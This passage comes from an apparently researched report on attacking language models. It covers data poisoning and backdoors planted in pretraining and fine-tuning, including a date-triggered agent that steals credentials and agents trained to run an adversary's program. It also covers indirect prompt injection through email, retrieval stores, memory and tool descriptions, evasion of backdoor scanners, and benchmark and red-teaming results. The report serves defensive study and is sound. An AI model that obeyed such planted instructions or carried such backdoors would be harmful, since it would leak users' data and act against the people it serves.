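Wikipedia is a tiny part of a modern training set, however, and much of the rest comes from ordinary web pages that the adversary doesn't own. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined whether comment sections could give access to those pages. They borrowed the idea from propaganda campaigns that post the same message in many places (a later section covers propaganda sites aimed at chatbots). In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, 3.4% had comments. Graf and colleagues replaced some of those comments with planted text in their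 own copies and ran the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training set. The planted text survived extraction from the page 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the pages that got that far passed the quality filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13% of all pages

At that rate, an adversary who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An adversary who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 successful comments on pages that the crawler visits, which automated posting could easily produce.

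These estimates come from one set of filters, and Graf and colleagues didn't post anything on real websites, where spam protection might have blocked their posts. They ruled out online advertising as a route because ad text usually loads separately and doesn't appear in Common Crawl's stored copy of the page.

### How many documents it takes

The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that the adversary controls a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. For the largest model in this study, 0.1% would have meant about 155,000 documents.

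Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which is roughly the most efficient ratio for a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

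Each poisoned document contained a short piece of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a long run of random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text. They compared the model's output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

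With 250 documents, the attack worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. With 100 it failed at every size. The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made 420,000 tokens, and their share of the training data varied widely:

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
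| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The same number of poisoned documents was enough to install the backdoor across runs, even though their share of the training data fell by a factor of 43 from the smallest run to the largest. Models of every size also learned the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text.

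Souly and colleagues then tried a different behaviour on Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many of them in the same training step made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

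The result is solid for what was tested, but it is often cited without its limits. Output in gibberish or German is not dangerous in itself, though gibberish could make a model useless on chosen topics. Anthropic notes in its summary that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws into code or get around safety rules. The largest model tested was also far smaller than today's leading models. Souly and colleagues did not put the poisoned models through the post-training that a commercial model gets, so they could not tell whether the backdoors would have survived it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

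Anthropic also argues that the adversary's main difficulty is getting into the training set at all, rather than inserting many documents, since anyone who can insert one page can make it longer. The defender has an advantage at this stage because the adversary must commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects it.

### From gibberish to harmful actions

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, took up two of the open questions, whether poisoned web text could make an agent do something harmful and whether the backdoor would survive clean post-training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data only to work as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download a program from the adversary's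 server and run it.

The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. One version used a string of unusual characters, which the adversary would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other used ordinary file paths containing a particular company's name, so the company's own requests would contain the trigger and the adversary would have nothing left to do after training. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if it issued the harmful command at least once. By this generous measure, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the file paths but only 10.5% with the unusual characters. The backdoor also worked on file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned text. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command.

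The style of the poisoned documents mattered too. Fake transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger had little effect, succeeding at most 3.2% of the time on the largest model. Documents that stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a routine software fix, worked far better. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way more easily than a belief about what a situation calls for. The more effective documents also look more normal, which is a problem for defenders.

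This attack was much larger than the one by Souly and colleagues, since a share of 0.1% meant 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the model produced the harmful command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more poisoned text than had reliably produced gibberish in models up to 13 billion parameters. So harmful actions probably take far more poison than gibberish does, at least with a rare trigger. The file-path trigger might need much less, since it was about nine times as effective at the full rate, but Hu and colleagues didn't test it at these lower rates.

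Success also rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% with the file paths, which suggests that larger models learn more from the same poisoned data. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so this doesn't test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as datasets grow.

The poisoned share still matters if the adversary simply wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled fraction e of the pretraining text and measured D, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The results roughly followed a power law:

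D ≈ C × eᵃ

If a model's training responded smoothly to small amounts of poison, damage would normally grow with the square of the poisoned share (a = 2), so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues found an exponent that wasn't a whole number. They show in a simplified model that this can happen when rare examples carry much of the useful information, because a learner that is sensitive to rare examples is also more sensitive to poison. They measured general quality, not backdoors, so their law is compatible with a backdoor requiring a constant number of poisoned documents.

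### False claims without a trigger

Some adversaries would have no use for a trigger because they want a chatbot to recommend a product or spread a medical falsehood to every user.

Alber and colleagues published a study of the medical case in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public training set, by adding AI-written false medical articles. Corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* puts the increase in harmful answers at 4.8%. Poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so these tests did not reveal the damage.

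As a remedy, the team checked the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and treatments. In a simulation, the checker caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its precision was 81.3%, so nearly one in five flagged items were false alarms. The checker also needs a reliable database of the relevant facts. Medicine has such databases, but nobody keeps one that records which suppliers are trustworthy.

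Graf and colleagues found a weaker and less lasting effect for commercial preferences. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and tested whether the models preferred statements favouring that company. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model favoured the adversary's choice 71.5% of the time after pretraining, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After post-training on clean conversations, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. About 40% of the effect remained after post-training in the smallest model, and less than 15% in the two largest.

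This seems to conflict with the agent experiment, where larger models were more vulnerable even after post-training, but the two attacks are quite different. Because a general preference can show up in any conversation about the companies, ordinary training on conversations may well weaken it. Clean training data doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger, so the backdoor stays dormant and the training doesn't push the model to unlearn it. The studies also used different models and training methods, so this explanation remains a guess.

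### Fine-tuning, human feedback and downloaded models

The company with the email assistant didn't pretrain its model but fine-tuned it on old correspondence, some of which outsiders wrote. Fine-tuning sets are small, so a few hundred bad examples can make up a noticeable part of one.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that normally refuses harmful requests, on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request containing a trigger with a response that complied. The attack's success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The fine-tuned model still refused harmful requests without the trigger. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service gave a similar result. Unlike the pretraining experiments, these planted a harmful behaviour,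 but the adversary needed access to a later and usually better-guarded dataset.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned several models on patient notes paired with harmful advice. GPT-4o recommended a vaccine for 99.5% of patients after clean fine-tuning and 20.4% after poisoned fine-tuning, while its recommendations of dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% to 60.2%. The poisoned models scored about the same as the others on medical exam questions. The attacks required a substantial proportion of poisoned examples, and for some tasks the effect kept growing until about 75% of the examples were poisoned.

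The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues changed how the models handled a whole task. Clean and poisoned examples then gave opposite answers to the same kind of question, and the models tended to learn the more common answer. With a trigger, the clean examples don't contradict the poisoned ones, so adding more clean examples has little effect. An outsider who slips a few misleading emails into the company's archive therefore probably can't change how the assistant answers everyone. Planting a triggered behaviour would be more realistic, if the outsider can supply enough examples of it.

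Attackers can also target human feedback. Developers often ask people to compare a model's answers, train a second model to predict their preferences, and use its scores to train the first. Someone who supplies dishonest ratings could teach the scoring model to reward harmful answers whenever a trigger is present. Souly and colleagues review a 2023 experiment in which Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor this way, and a later benchmark in which Fu and others showed that such attacks are feasible across several methods of learning from preferences. These studies didn't vary the mixture of clean and poisoned ratings in a way that would separate the effect of the number of poisoned ratings from the effect of their share, so it's unclear whether a constant number suffices here too.

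A malicious supplier has the easiest task because it controls all of the training. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a downloadable agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy gave the date as 2026 and added a tool call that sent out the user's credentials. The resulting agent did its job normally and also stole credentials when the date was in 2026, so a customer who tested it with a 2025 date would have noticed nothing. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the backdoor worked. When they outnumbered the clean ones, the agent began to misbehave without the trigger, which would make it easier to catch. Suppliers can also skip the training data and edit a model's weights directly. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false medical facts this way in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*.

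### Keeping poison out of the dataset

Developers already filter web text for quality, which stops most of what an adversary might plant in comments. But the filters are designed to remove bad writing, and poisoned text can be well written. Graf and colleagues found no significant difference in pass rates between pages with planted comments and pages with the original comments.

A filter also has to be very good to stop an attack that needs few documents. If 5,000 poisoned documents reach the filter and 250 are enough for the attack, the filter has to remove more than 95% of them. To leave only 100, the number with which the attack failed in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, it has to remove 98%. The adversary can run public filters in advance and keep only the text that passes.

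Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference in Graf's test because the tool compared whole pages, and two pages with the same planted comment usually differ in everything else. An adversary can also vary the text, as Hu and colleagues did by having a language model write about 10,000 topics in 50 styles.

Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf's experiments, rewriting removed gibberish of the kind that Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived. This is another reason to be careful about combining the two studies. The 250 documents were long and full of random tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words of normal English, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would plant a backdoor.

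Graf and colleagues propose treating comments differently from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time. They didn't test these ideas. Favouring trusted sources would also reduce the risk, but the training data would lose much of the web's variety.

A signed snapshot protects against content that changes after it is collected. The publisher computes a cryptographic hash of each item, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the item changes, and signs the list of hashes so that nobody can replace it unnoticed. Anyone who downloads the data later discards any item whose hash doesn't match. This prevents the expired-domain attack if the list is trustworthy and the items were clean when the publisher collected them. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six datasets published hashes of their images.

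Checking images against their original hashes also rejects those with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues compared a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018 with a fresh download in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A strict check would have discarded the other 62% of the surviving images, which had changed, perhaps often because websites had resized or compressed them. Fingerprints that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but an adversary can design a poisoned image to match the original's fingerprint.

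Carlini and colleagues suggested taking the snapshot of Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours. At the time, vandalism lasted 2.5 hours on average, so a bad edit would usually be gone before the snapshot reached it. They calculated that this would protect 89.5% of articles, though an attacker who kept restoring the edit from new accounts could succeed more often. Another option is to hold the snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before release, which would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Neither defense helps with a subtle falsehood that no editor notices, and most of the web has no editors watching it.

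### Limiting what each item can do

Another approach assumes that some poisoned data will get in and limits how much each item can affect the output. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) uses a hash of each item to divide the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and takes a vote among the models. A planted item can therefore change at most one model's vote.

Suppose 250 models vote on whether an email is spam, and 150 vote yes and 100 vote no. In the worst case, each planted item turns a yes into a no, which narrows the gap by two. After 24 such changes the vote is 126 to 124, and the answer stands. A 25th makes it 125 to 125, and the result depends on the rule for ties. In general, with a votes for the winner and b for the runner-up, the answer is certain to withstand m planted items as long as

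m < (a − b)/2

which here means m < 25. An item that the adversary alters instead of adding may count twice, since the old version disappears from one part and the new version may land in another.

The guarantee covers any poisoned content, but only up to 24 planted items, far below 250. Even a unanimous vote among 250 models would raise it only to 124. To withstand 250 planted items with the same 60-to-40 split, a developer would need more than 2,500 models. Dividing the 260 billion tokens of the largest training run by Souly and colleagues among them would give each model about 100 million, a sixtieth of what the smallest run in that study used. Small models trained on so little text would perform poorly and disagree more, which would lower the guarantee further.

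The number of planted images a defence can withstand depends heavily on the task. *Deep Partition Aggregation* guaranteed at least half of its answers against more than 500 planted images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that models classify easily, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by reusing each part of the data in several models, which allows a more precise count of the worst case.

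The real protection may be better than the guaranteed figure, which assumes that one planted item can corrupt a model. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents failed to plant their backdoor in a model. If each model in the vote also needed more than 100, corrupting 25 of them would take over 2,500 documents. This is a rough extrapolation, since other attacks might need fewer. Voting suits a spam filter better than an email assistant, because an assistant writes free text. The models would have to vote on each word, and the company would have to run all of them for every reply.

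### Finding or removing a backdoor afterwards

A company that downloads a model can't filter its training data, and the most obvious test, measuring the model's performance, is nearly useless for detecting backdoors. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%.

Scanners look for the backdoor directly. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, developed a scan that reads a model's weights without running the model and ranks every token in the model's vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. In two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the scan ranked a correct token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When Khilar trained eight models to evade the scan, the overall ranking no longer put the trigger first, although traces of it remained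 in particular places in the weights. An adversary who knows about the scan can defeat it, at least in its present form.

Other methods give less definite answers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoored model triggered by a marker about deployment. The method produced phrases related to deployment, which would help an investigator, but none of them triggered the backdoor. Scanners can also raise false alarms. The one in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies, even though it couldn't link them to a harmful action. Rejecting every model with that label might leave a company with none to use.

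An ordinary trigger, such as a date or a file path, could be even harder to recognise, because a scan that reports a common word gives an investigator little evidence of a backdoor. As the previous section explained, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some simple kinds of model, no efficient inspection can find a well-made backdoor.

Further training on clean data sometimes weakens a backdoor. After planting the switch to German, Souly and colleagues trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly faded. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had only three cases and drew no general rule. The agent backdoor was more persistent. With the file-path trigger, its success rates after three successive stages of clean post-training were 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7%.

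Yang and colleagues tried shrinking the largest weight changes from fine-tuning, because poisoned fine-tuning tended to produce larger changes. At best, this cut unnecessary X-ray recommendations from 100% to 72%, and it helped less on the tasks where the attack was strongest.

Retraining from scratch on clean data would certainly remove a backdoor, but the developer would have to know which data to leave out and pay for the whole training run again. The company with the email assistant can't do either for a model it downloaded. Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's commands before they run and to limit what the agent can do.

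## Experiments that plant hostile text in what a running system reads

Poisoned training data has to survive filtering and several stages of further training before it affects anyone. An adversary can avoid those steps by planting text in what a running assistant reads. A single email or document can change what the assistant does the same day, even if the model was never poisoned.

### From a stranger's email to a leaked contract

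Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's email. An adversary sent one of the messages and, below some ordinary business text, included an instruction to find a contract and send it to an outside address. The assistant's software fetches the message and adds it to the model's input, next to the employee's request and the developer's instructions.

If the model treats the planted line as part of its task, it writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in its settings, such as a search term or a recipient. An ordinary program, not the model, carries out the call with the company's credentials. The program fetches the contract and adds it to the model's input. The model then writes another tool call, and the program emails the contract to the adversary. The employee may see only a normal summary.

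The attack fails if any of these steps fails. The employee might never ask about that message, the model might ignore the planted line, or the program might block file transfers to an unknown address. Many experiments start with the hostile text already in the model's input, so their success rates don't reflect the difficulty of getting it there.

A system that has no tool for sending messages can still leak a secret by loading a web address that contains it, as in the ChatGPT flaw described earlier.

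In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave the first full account of this attack and named it indirect prompt injection. They built a mock assistant that could search the web, open pages, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes. In one test, a hostile email made the assistant look through the address book and forward the email, which could then infect other people's assistants. In another, planted text made the assistant save part of the attack in its notes. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked about the last conversation, which led it to read the notes. It then fell under the adversary's control again, though the only effect in this test was that it talked like a pirate.

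The researchers also tried the attack on real products, using web pages and code they had prepared. Text hidden in a page got Bing Chat to coax a user into giving his name and then offer him a link that would pass the name on. The hidden text only instructed the model to be persuasive without raising suspicion, and the model generated the tactics. Bing Chat also followed hidden instructions of a kind that it blocked when users typed them. Comments planted in a software package could influence the code that GitHub Copilot suggested, but they were much less effective inside larger programs.

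These demonstrations established that each step could work. Greshake and colleagues didn't measure how often, and the mock assistant's tools returned only prepared content.

### False answers in a document store

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, measured success rates for a different attack, which plants false documents in the store that a RAG system searches. Such a system converts the question Q and every stored text T into embeddings, here one list of numbers for a whole text, and scores how similar they are:

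score(Q, T) = sim(f(Q), g(T))

The system scores each stored text by how similar its embedding is to the question's, and passes the k highest-scoring texts to the model. A planted text therefore has to resemble the question closely enough to be among those k, and then lead the model to the adversary's answer. A text that merely repeats the question scores high but contains no answer, so the planted texts had one part that resembled the question and another that stated the false answer as fact. The adversary didn't need to read the stored texts or query the model.

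The main test used 100 factual questions and a store of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. With five planted texts per question and five passages retrieved (k = 5), the system gave the adversary's answer 97% of the time, whether it used PaLM 2 or GPT-4. The success rate was 3% when the planted texts only repeated the question and 69% when they contained only the false statement.

Five texts are about 0.0002% of that store, but the percentage matters little because a planted text competes only with the few passages that could answer its target question. The attack still succeeded 95% of the time on the same set of questions in a store of 21 million passages.

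The number of correct passages that reach the model alongside the false ones matters more. The adversary had planted as many texts as the system retrieved, so the model often saw nothing else. When the system retrieved more than five, some were correct passages and the success rate fell. *PoisonedRAG* succeeds only when the false texts retrieved outnumber the correct ones, according to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which proposes an attack for less favourable conditions. *PoisonedRAG* was also weaker against an agent that could search several times before answering, with success rates of 52% to 72%.

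*PoisonedRAG* tested models from 2023 or earlier, so its percentages aren't a guide to current systems. But its planted texts, like the fraudster's invoice in the section on theory, contain false claims and no instructions, so separating instructions from data wouldn't by itself stop the attack.

### Instructions that stay in memory

Researchers studied planted text in fixed document stores before they turned to memory, which the assistant writes itself. An early attack called MINJA planted false records in memory using only ordinary queries. Chu reports that 98.2% of its attempts to plant a record succeeded. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that MINJA achieved its final goal more than 70% of the time on most datasets, but says the tests largely used idealised settings.

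In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against an adversary who controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read. The adversary uses the document to try to make the assistant store a false memory about the user. For the attack to succeed, the system must retrieve that memory in a later conversation and the model must act on it.

Models differed widely in how many of the false memories they stored. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% and Kimi-K2.6 stored 95%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 meant to change an agent's actions. But once the system had retrieved a false memory, models took the action the adversary wanted in 60% to 89% of tests.

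That range isn't the success rate of the whole attack, because Pulipaka and colleagues tested the later stages separately so that they could include models that rarely stored anything. For systems in which a separate program manages the memory, they estimated that the whole attack produced the adversary's intended behaviour in 41.0% to 73.9% of tests on ordinary conversation, and in up to 66% of agent tests where the task was close to the adversary's goal.

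A false memory can also do harm repeatedly. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely suggests the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice, while one that stores the claim as a preference might leak every invoice from then on.

One benchmark plants hostile text once, in the result of a single tool call, then tracks the agent through later tasks without further action by the adversary. It has 155 sequences of tasks and supports five memory systems, which store information in different forms, such as linked notes or extracted facts. Some sequences start with dozens of harmless conversations, to test whether the planted text gets lost among other memories. All five systems were vulnerable, to very different degrees. Revising the text to suit a particular memory system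 increased the attack's success by about 2% to 31%.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues also tracked how the planted text survived. Sometimes the system kept retrieving the original entry. In other cases, the agent acted on the entry and then saved a record of what it had done, creating a new entry with the same instruction. Deleting the original might then not be enough, because a company would also have to find the copies, which the agent may have reworded.

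An attack can transfer between models less well than these results suggest. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack that aims to make an agent give a chosen response whenever a certain topic comes up. It needs only one interaction with the agent and no access to the memory store. On the MemoryOS memory system, its best retrieval rate was 35.4% and its best attack success rate was 76.6%. But it worked mainly on the model families the researchers had tuned it for, so an adversary would want to know which model the company uses.

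*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that storing and retrieving information aggressively makes agents better at long tasks but easier to poison, so companies that make an agent's memory more cautious give up some performance on those tasks. In April 2026, Chu still found no benchmark in the surveyed literature that covered attacks across sessions, so this evidence is new and few researchers have had time to check it.

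### The same text in a tool's description

A model reads each tool's description before it chooses a tool, and reads the tool's output afterwards. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put identical hostile text in one place or the other and kept everything else the same. They tested 13 models on simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. The average success rates were fairly close, at 37.5% for outputs and 31.5% for descriptions, but individual models differed a great deal:

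| Model | Success through tool outputs | Success through tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |

GPT-5.4 appeared immune when the hostile text was in tool outputs, but not when it was in descriptions. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model that looked safer in one test looked less safe in the other. Developers may have trained some newer models to distrust tool outputs, while descriptions still appear alongside the developer's own material. The experiment doesn't test this guess.

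For the typical model, testing only outputs underestimated the worse of the two rates by just 1.4 percentage points, and Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 account for most of the average gap. Sakib and colleagues used one main type of hostile text, and other wording might produce a different ranking.

The two columns also involve different adversaries. A stranger can get text into a tool's output by sending an email, but needs control of the tool itself to change its description. For the company, the second column mostly concerns the suppliers of its connectors.

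Hostile text can also reach an agent through add-on packages of instructions, often called skills. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* (2026) covered 14,560 runs of one agent and found that hostile text could enter through web text, files and skills. One style of plain-text attack succeeded 17.0% of the time. The company used its own scanning tool, so the test is better evidence that these routes exist than of how common such failures are.

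### How AgentDojo works

*MemoryDojo* and the experiments on tool descriptions both take their tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, and fills them with invented emails, files, bookings and payments.

Each environment has user tasks, which are ordinary requests, and injection tasks, which are the adversary's goals. In the workspace, for example, a user might ask how many appointments there are today, while planted text contains an instruction to email a security code to the adversary. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, so it has 144 cases. The first version had 629 cases in all. A later version has 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026), mainly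 because the workspace grew from 240 cases to 560.

Researchers plant the hostile text in places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and where the agent will look while doing the user's task. Afterwards, a program checks the state of the environment to see whether the agent sent an email or transferred money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the planted text might fool it too.

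AgentDojo reports three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the adversary's goal is met.

The first two measures matter because an agent that does nothing would have a perfect security record. Researchers don't always apply them in the same way. *SecOPD* measures utility under attack only by whether the agent completes the user's task, so if the agent completes it and also sends out the security code, the case counts as a success for both the user and the attacker.

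In 2024, the most effective version of the standard attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o. More capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weaker ones were unable to complete the adversary's task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo also gives agents the injection tasks as ordinary requests, to help distinguish agents that resist an attack from those that can't do the task.

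Recent models resist the standard attack much better. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no added defence. Not all developers have made the same progress, and an earlier NIST evaluation found that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading American ones.

An attack success rate of zero may overstate a model's resistance. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with the default instructions, partly because the model often put off payments when the request lacked details. The researchers therefore used a prompt telling the model that it had enough information to act. The standard scoring also counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the adversary's goal with the correct details, so an agent that tries to pay a thief but enters the wrong account number passes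 the security test.

### Why fixed attacks understate the risk

Debenedetti and colleagues warned from the start that AgentDojo shouldn't become a fixed list of attacks, because it is easy to build a weak defence that stops any single attack. Once an attack is public, developers can train their models to resist it. A falling attack success rate might then mean that models are harder to fool in general, or only that they were trained to resist those attacks.

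CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, shows how much more often new attacks can succeed than existing ones. Staff at CAISI, a centre within NIST, worked with the UK AI Security Institute to attack an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time in the workspace environment. The team wrote new attacks using some of the user tasks and tested them on others, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to know exactly what the agent was doing.

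Later work found similar results. In *IterInject* (2026), automated attacks that learned from their failures outperformed AgentDojo's fixed wording on all four models. *MUZZLE*, by Syros, Rose and colleagues, found 44 new attacks on simulated websites by letting software choose both where to put the hostile text and what to write. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that human attackers got past all 13 models in a public contest, which a later section covers. A low score on a fixed benchmark is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what a determined adversary could achieve.

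AgentDojo also normally tries each attack once, although a model can respond differently to the same input. CAISI repeated attacks on five injection tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen close to 100%, so some attacks must have failed far more consistently than others.

Attacks can also succeed more often when the user's request is vague. *AutoDojo*, which generates new attacks, sorted user tasks by how much they left the agent to decide. In the banking environment, its attacks on Gemini-2.5-Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time with the vaguest requests, compared with 23.2% and 13.9% for the two more specific groups. An extra payment can look like part of the job if the user wrote "deal with this bill", but not if they wrote "pay this supplier £200". A benchmark with mostly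 precise requests could therefore make an assistant look safer than it would be with busy employees, whose requests may be vaguer.

Fixed benchmarks can also give a high security score to an agent that ignores every instruction in the text it fetches, but real work often involves following such instructions, such as those in a software project's setup guide. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that includes helpful instructions from third parties along with longer tasks.

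### Changed answers and changed records

These experiments all report attack success rates, but they count different outcomes as success. In *PoisonedRAG* and *InjecMEM*, the adversary changed what the system wrote. In AgentDojo and the experiments based on its tasks, the adversary made an agent take actions such as sending an email or moving money, though only in a simulation. *Hidden in Memory* tested both kinds of goal. One planted memory might make an assistant recommend a certain brand of drink, while another might make it upload the user's exported files to the adversary's server.

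A changed answer usually does harm only if somebody relies on it, so a person has a chance to notice the mistake. When an agent acts on the answer on its own, nobody has that chance. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a hotel listing with planted text that makes the agent always choose that hotel. The attack changes only a recommendation, but an agent with permission to book would turn it into a purchase.

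Actions also differ in severity. CAISI's five injection tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and one involved copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The 57% average gave all five equal weight. Running the malicious program was one of the most dangerous attacks, because it could give the adversary control of the user's computer, and it was also one of the more successful. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often, but a single success could cost a company far more than many harmless emails.

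## Red-teaming contests and repeated attacks on leading models

Testing a model against a fixed list of attacks underestimates what a determined adversary can do, so AI developers also pay people to attack their models. Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In a red-teaming contest, many people do this for prize money, and they can see how a model responds and try something else.

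### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The security company Gray Swan ran such a contest in late 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%).

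The contest had 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping, finance or home automation. In another 15 it worked on software, and in the remaining 8 it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began partway through a conversation in which a user had given the agent an ordinary task. The participant wrote text to fill a blank in one piece of outside content.

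In one scenario, which closely resembles the company's email assistant, a user asks whether anything urgent has arrived. The participant, who controls part of a marketing email in the inbox, tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would then see a normal summary and miss the deadline.

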